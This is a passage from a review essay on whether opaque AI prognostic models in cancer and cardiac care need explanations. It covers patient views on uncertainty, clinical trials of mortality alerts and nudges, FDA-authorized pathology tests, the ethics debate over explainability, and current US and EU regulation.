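By contrast, members of several patient and public groups that advise researchers told Riley and colleagues that they would generally want to know the uncertainty in their own prediction. A group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, wanted doctors to include uncertainty intervals when they explain a choice of treatment. One member recalled a consultant who had spoken of a "70% chance of survival", and now wondered how reliable that figure was. The member thought an interval might have led to different treatment and would have given the family a chance to weigh the benefits of treatment against its side effects. The member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty in any predictive model.

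The same person accepted that some patients and parents would not want this information, and asked whether it matters when only one treatment is available. These groups are also not a sample of patients in general, and people who volunteer to advise on research probably want more information than most. Riley and colleagues do not report how many members held each view.

The opponents are right that 70% expresses uncertainty, but it expresses only aleatory uncertainty, and a patient who hears only that number can't tell whether the interval around it is narrow or wide. Whether the width is worth mentioning depends largely on what the patient could do about it. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with a 0.5% estimated risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. He might reasonably decide against a biopsy if he were 85 and had several other illnesses, but if he were 40 and healthy,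 he might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

Riley and colleagues want models to report their uncertainty but do not recommend telling every patient about it by default. They want doctors to adapt the conversation to the person and the decision. Macmillan Cancer Support, a British charity, advises clinicians to be honest about uncertainty and to recognize it as a source of distress.

This position seems reasonable, since the experiments found that reactions vary with personality, education and the wish to know, but it is hard to put into practice. A doctor can ask whether a patient wants to hear how reliable the forecast is, but many of the women in the breast cancer study did not understand that question. The doctor would also need to know that the range is accurate before telling anyone, and coverage tests of neural survival models often put that in doubt.

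### Missing tests

None of these studies used a real deep survival model. The women with breast cancer faced a real decision and saw forecasts from a working survival tool, but nobody varied the forecasts or added a range. The surgical trial randomly assigned real patients but did not use a model. In the remaining experiments, people judged the risk of an invented person or imagined being one, so a mistake or a fright had no consequences for them. The experiments on ranges also measured feelings, understanding and memory much more than choices. The Ewing sarcoma group member's claim that an interval might have changed the treatment is therefore still untested.

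## What happened when opaque prognoses were used in real care

Most of the experiments described so far used invented patients. Several hospitals have tried opaque forecasts on real patients, some in randomized trials. If doctors refused to act on a prognosis without seeing how it was reached, the forecasts would not have changed care in these trials.

### An alert with no reasons

Lin and colleagues published a trial of a neural network in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Their network uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. It gives a risk score, not a survival curve. According to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, the system classified patients with scores in the top 5% as being at high risk of death within 90 days.

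The trial included 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the researchers randomized individual patients. One doctor could therefore have patients in both groups. For about half of the patients, the doctor received a text message within minutes if the network predicted a high risk. For the rest, the network ran without showing the doctor its results.

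The message said that the patient's ECG indicated a high risk of mortality and added, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events* (Iapoce, 2024) reports that a link led to the ECG and the network's prediction. The doctor therefore learned that the risk was high, but not which features of the recording made it high. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), Lin explains that the researchers asked the doctors to take the alerts seriously and choose the care themselves.

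| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at high risk | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Deaths, high-risk patients | 16% | 23% |
| Deaths from heart causes, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% |

High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which shows that the doctors acted on the alerts. These patients' hazard of death was 0.69 times that of high-risk patients in the other group (95% interval 0.53 to 0.90). Topol points out in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that almost all of the benefit was in this high-risk group, as expected if the alerts caused it.

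The large drop in heart deaths is based on few cases. Each group had roughly 700 high-risk patients, so 2.4% is about 17 deaths and 0.2% is one or two. HCPLive (2024) reports a hazard ratio of 0.07 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.56, which is compatible with a moderate benefit or a very large one. The alerts seem to have prevented roughly 50 deaths among high-risk patients, and only about 15 of those were heart deaths. Topol regards the unknown mechanism as the trial's main limitation.

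Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggested to Merschel that the patients may have done better because doctors spent more time with them and ordered more tests. If so, the doctors still acted on unexplained alerts, which is evidence against the claim that opacity prevents use. But no group of doctors received alerts about randomly chosen patients, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the network identifying the right ones.

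The trial also couldn't show whether explanations would have helped, because none of the alerts included one. The doctors had been asked to take the alerts seriously, so their response may reflect that request as much as trust in the network. By late 2023, 14 military hospitals in Taiwan were using the system.

Alerts do not always change care. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of an ECG model for detecting hearts that pump weakly. In the AI group, doctors ordered a heart ultrasound for 17.1% of patients and 4.3% died, compared with 17.3% and 4.5% in the control group. There was also no difference among patients classified as high-risk. Doctors are probably less likely to ignore a warning that a patient may soon die than one about heart function, but nobody has compared the two directly.

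### Prompting a conversation that oncologists put off

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used predicted mortality to prompt serious illness conversations, in which a clinician asks patients what they understand about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. Most people with cancer die without a record of such a conversation. The model uses electronic health records to predict death within 180 days. It is not a neural network and does not forecast survival times.

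Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, report the first 16 weeks of the trial, which involved 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinics started without prompts, and every four weeks two more randomly chosen groups of clinics began receiving them. Each Thursday, clinicians got an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', with a link to a list of up to six patients due the following week. These were the patients with the highest predicted risk of death, as long as it was at least 10%. On the morning of the visit, clinicians who hadn't opted out got a text message reminding them to consider the conversation.

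The list identified the patients, gave the author and date of any earlier conversation, and included a box for declining the reminder. Manz and colleagues mention no reasons for the predictions. Even so, conversations took place at 15.2% of visits with high-risk patients, up from 3.6%.

The increase mostly lasted. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the trial included 20,506 patients. The last four rows of the table cover patients who died.

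| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, visits with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation, visits with other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in the hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrollment in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

(The drugs are chemotherapy and immunotherapy.)

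Of the four end-of-life outcomes, only late drug treatment changed significantly, and that result is less secure than the rise in conversations. In the period without prompts, 24 of 231 patients received late treatment, so the comparison depends on a small number of cases. Among the high-risk patients the prompts were meant for, the drop from 8.3% to 7.2% was not statistically significant. All the clinics had the prompts from the 17th week on, so most of the follow-up had no comparison group. The last weeks of follow-up were in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic may have changed how oncologists treated dying patients. The researchers also did not ask patients whether the conversations had helped them.

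It is unclear how much of the effect came from the predictions. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, so the emails and reminders must have changed habits more generally. But clinicians had already been getting weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year before the trial, which mainly added the list of names and the text messages. Manz and colleagues suspect that sending reminders by default mattered most.

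The trial is also the best evidence from real care that opacity limits use. Even with the prompts, clinicians recorded no conversation at more than 80% of visits with high-risk patients. Parikh, who later ran the experiment with hypothetical lung cancer forecasts, said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of physicians produced most of the increase. Others doubted the model because it flagged patients who did not seem high-risk to them. Parikh thinks clinicians need to know why the algorithm makes a prediction to trust it.

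That may be right, but the complaint he describes is that the model was wrong, and an explanation would settle that only if it convinced the physician. By the end of the follow-up, 35% of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the rest. The model was good at finding patients in danger, but most of those it flagged were still alive, so a physician could easily remember them as false alarms. Manz and colleagues list other reasons for the missing conversations, including lack of time and conversations that clinicians held but did not record in a form the researchers could count.

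Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues found a similar pattern in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a study of mortality alerts for hospital patients. When a hospital doctor agreed with an alert, the patient was much more likely to have a recorded discussion of goals, a palliative care referral or a change in resuscitation instructions. But the doctors' judgment did not meaningfully improve the prediction of who would die. Selecting the alerts that doctors agreed with did about as well as raising the model's threshold to 50%, although it caught more of the patients who later died. Disagreement therefore seems to stop doctors from acting, but it isn't a very good guide to when an alert is wrong. The study was observational, and doctors may have agreed most readily about patients who already needed a palliative care referral.

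In a later trial with 4,450 patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, prompting both clinicians and patients improved results only marginally over an active control. A trial comparing the same list of names with and without reasons would test Parikh's explanation directly.

### What oncologists miss without the model

Ignoring a forecast does no harm if the doctor already predicts as well as the model. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether doctors do so at City of Hope, a cancer center in California. Whenever clinicians ordered a new treatment for a patient with metastatic cancer, they had to answer whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. A model made of 357 decision trees estimated the same patient's risk, using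 up to 493 variables. The clinicians did not see its estimates, so neither prediction influenced the other. Like the Pennsylvania model, this one was opaque but was not a neural network.

The comparison covered 3,099 pairs of predictions by the model and 74 clinicians. The researchers set the model's threshold so that it identified the same share of deaths as the clinicians, about 30%. Of the patients the clinicians thought might die, 34.8% did, compared with 60.0% of those the model flagged. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 150 die, the clinicians and the model would each identify about 45 of the deaths, but the clinicians would raise about 84 false alarms and the model about 30.

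The model's advantage over clinicians was statistically significant for breast and digestive cancers but not for lung, urinary and genital, or rare cancers, which had fewer patients. Much of the advantage came from patients very close to death. When Zachariah and colleagues excluded visits in the last 36 days of life, the clinicians and the model were about equally precise. A warning a few weeks before death may come too late for the planning that serious illness conversations are meant to allow.

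Answering the question was also not quite the same as making a forecast, because an oncologist who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of dying might reasonably say that death would not be surprising. The researchers, by contrast, could set the model's threshold wherever they liked. Still, the clinicians rarely revised their answers. Among patients who changed treatment and had several assessments, the correct answer changed for 155, but the clinicians changed theirs for only 31.

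The City of Hope comparison measured accuracy, but nobody saw the model's forecasts, so they could not change anyone's care. The Pennsylvania trial measured behavior and found that forecasts changed care, but nobody recorded whether clinicians' own estimates became more accurate. Zachariah and colleagues intended the silent test at City of Hope partly to give the model a track record, so that oncologists would be more willing to accept it before it went into the hospital's records system. Several of the patients interviewed about glioblastoma also wanted a track record before trusting a model.

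### A prostate cancer test based on images

US regulators have also authorized an opaque prognostic network. ArteraAI Prostate is a deep learning program that estimates the ten-year risk that prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body or kill the patient. The FDA (2025) authorized it on July 31, 2025, for men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread and who could have treatment aimed at a cure. Its only input is scanned slides of the biopsy, which a pathologist uploads.

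The doctor receives a category (low, intermediate or high) for each of the two risks. For men in the low and intermediate categories, the report gives an individual percentage for the risk of spread. None of these outputs shows which features of the tissue raised the risk.

The developers trained the network on slides from several clinical trials and studies, which included 1,133 cases of distant spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. In the main validation study, which covered 886 patients at three American sites, the FDA found that the ten-year risk of distant spread was 3.3% in the low-risk category, 28.1% in the high-risk category and 8.1% overall.

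The categories may not mean the same thing for everyone. The table shows the ten-year risk of distant spread by group.

| Patients | Low category | High category | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9.0% | 35.6% | 13.5% |
| Other | 2.9% | 27.4% | 7.7% |

An African American man whom the program labeled low-risk had a higher estimated risk than the average for other men. But only 72 of the patients were African American, so the 9.0% figure reflects a few cases at most, and the true figure could be much closer to 2.9%. The FDA tells users to take the small number of African American patients into account, but it isn't obvious how a doctor should do that with one patient's report.

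Artera also offers a laboratory version that combines a slide with clinical facts, including age, tumor grade and the blood level of the protein PSA (*A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker*). In March 2024, Urology Times reported that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), whose guidelines many American oncologists follow, had included the test with an evidence rating of IB. This is a high rating for a test that its developers checked on stored samples from earlier trials. The 2026 guidelines still highlight it, according to UroToday's *APCCC 2026*.

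The benefit of the laboratory version is less certain. *Optimizing clinical risk stratification of localized prostate cancer* reports that it improved AUC over the NCCN risk categories by 0.02 to 0.14, depending on the outcome. Those categories are broad, so an interpretable model that used exact PSA levels and ages might also outperform them. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that the scores distinguished men at higher and lower risk in a separate check on 318 men from another trial.

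All of this is evidence that the test predicts outcomes. The guideline committee accepted its good predictions without an explanation of how the test reached them or proof that patients fared better. Researchers began to study prospectively whether using the test leads to better decisions only after it had reached the guidelines. Imaging Technology News (2026) announced in August that a national registry of the test's clinical usefulness had enrolled its first patient.

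A second Artera product, ArteraAI Breast, gives doctors slightly more help in interpreting a result. The FDA cleared it on May 4, 2026 (FDA, 2026). It uses slides along with age, tumor size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, its report gives a risk score, a category, and the rates of distant spread observed in the validation study after five and ten years. A doctor can therefore tell a patient how often cancer spread in earlier patients with similar results, but still can't explain why this patient's score is high.

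### Patients whose oncologist used a calculator

*Is There a Relationship between Shared Decision Making and Breast Cancer Patients' Trust* (Engelhardt, Smets and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that patients trusted their doctors less when the doctors consulted an opaque forecast, which even doctors who accept such forecasts might worry about. The study analyzed 101 recorded consultations about further treatment for early breast cancer. In 60 of them, the oncologist used Adjuvant!, the survival calculator described earlier, which is not a neural network.

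The patients trusted their oncologists highly, with an average score of 4.1 out of 5. Those whose oncologist had used the calculator scored 4.1 points higher in total. The total appears to be the sum of 18 answers, which would make the difference only about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The interval for the difference in total score ran from 0.2 to 8.1 points, so the true difference could be close to zero.

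Engelhardt and colleagues did not decide who would use the calculator, and oncologists who like to show figures may be more open in other ways. With only 18 oncologists, a few especially trusted ones could account for the result. The association also came from backward selection among 12 possible factors, so it could easily be due to chance. The study gives some reassurance that a calculator need not damage trust in the doctor, but it does not show that using one increases that trust. It also did not measure whether patients trusted the calculator or understood how it worked.

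### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can be justified in using a model nobody can explain if rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and find no consensus. They treat London as the leading figure on one side and place Luciano Floridi on the other. Floridi wants explainability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

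London points out that doctors often do not know what causes a disease or how a treatment works, so many ordinary decisions already rest on observed associations. Another writer quoted in the review cites acetaminophen and metformin, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how they work. London adds that careful trials have often been more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. A less accurate test also harms patients, because it misses some people who are ill and leads doctors to treat others needlessly. On this view, a doctor who chooses a less accurate model because it can be explained is accepting avoidable harm to patients.

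The last step of London's argument assumes that the interpretable model is less accurate. Rudin denies this for tables of clinical variables, and the benchmarks mostly support her. London's argument is therefore stronger for ECGs and tumor slides, where a doctor may have no interpretable model that predicts as well.

One reply is that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health, because the outcome depends on how people respond to the prediction. Evidence from real care supports this. The City of Hope model was more precise than the oncologists but helped nobody while it ran silently, and the Pennsylvania prompts changed conversations far more than they changed the last weeks of life. This is a good objection to approving a model on its accuracy alone, but it isn't really an argument for explanations, because a trial can measure the effect on patients directly, as the ECG trial did.

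Critics also doubt that a trial of a model proves as much as a trial of a drug. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the patients or equipment differ. The review cites a system for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. A hospital's patient population can also change over time. At City of Hope, the model's hospital-wide ability to rank patients declined in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept many people away, and recovered that summer.

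Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the training data and the testing, which developers can disclose without explaining individual outputs. They add that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation. This seems mostly right. The FDA's conditions for ArteraAI Prostate take this approach by limiting the program to scanners on which it has been tested. But outside testing misses faults that all the test hospitals share, such as the habit of leaving a patient's route to the hospital blank in an emergency. Explanations may help developers find those faults.

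An opaque model can also hide bias. One critic says that a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but does know which facts about the patient went into the decision and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare a patient with a network's training data too. The prostate test partly supports this reply. Outcome data revealed a possible difference between African American and other men without any explanation of the network, but only because somebody had recorded race and reported the results separately. There were too few patients to settle whether the difference was real.

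The dispute over responsibility is harder to resolve with data. Some critics believe that doctors who act on an unexplained output fail in their duty to examine the evidence. Blackman and Veerapen contest this by comparing such outputs with clinical guidelines. They also object that many critics write as if doctors who consult an opaque tool let it make the decision. A doctor who weighs the prostate test's result together with a man's age and PSA level is still making the decision and can answer for it.

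The comparison with guidelines works less well when the doctor and the tool disagree. A guideline normally comes with reasons, so a doctor can see when they do not apply, for example to a patient with a second serious illness, but a risk category given without reasons does not allow that check. Doctors may also defer to the tool more than they intend, like the cardiologists in the heartbeat experiment, who accepted most of the model's mistakes.

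### What the rules require as of December 2026

The FDA's 2025 order on prognostic software that analyzes images of cancer requires the label to describe the inputs, the outputs and whatever users need to interpret them. The label must also include instructions for doctors to use the software alongside a complete standard evaluation, and a description of when the software may fail, including any limits in the data behind it. Developers must test the software on independent patients and analyze relevant groups separately. The order does not require a reason for an individual patient's score.

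In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images or signals cannot qualify, so a network that reads ECGs or pathology slides would need FDA review however well its predictions were explained.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more. It classes AI medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk, which would cover most prognostic networks. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. The Act does not ban opaque networks or prescribe a method of explanation. Under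 its original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest, so they do not yet bind the makers of such networks.

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, mainly those made without real human involvement. It would normally not cover a decision by a doctor who considers a forecast along with other evidence. Blackman and Veerapen's review describes the law as disputed, with some writers finding a legal right to an explanation and others only a recommendation to give one.
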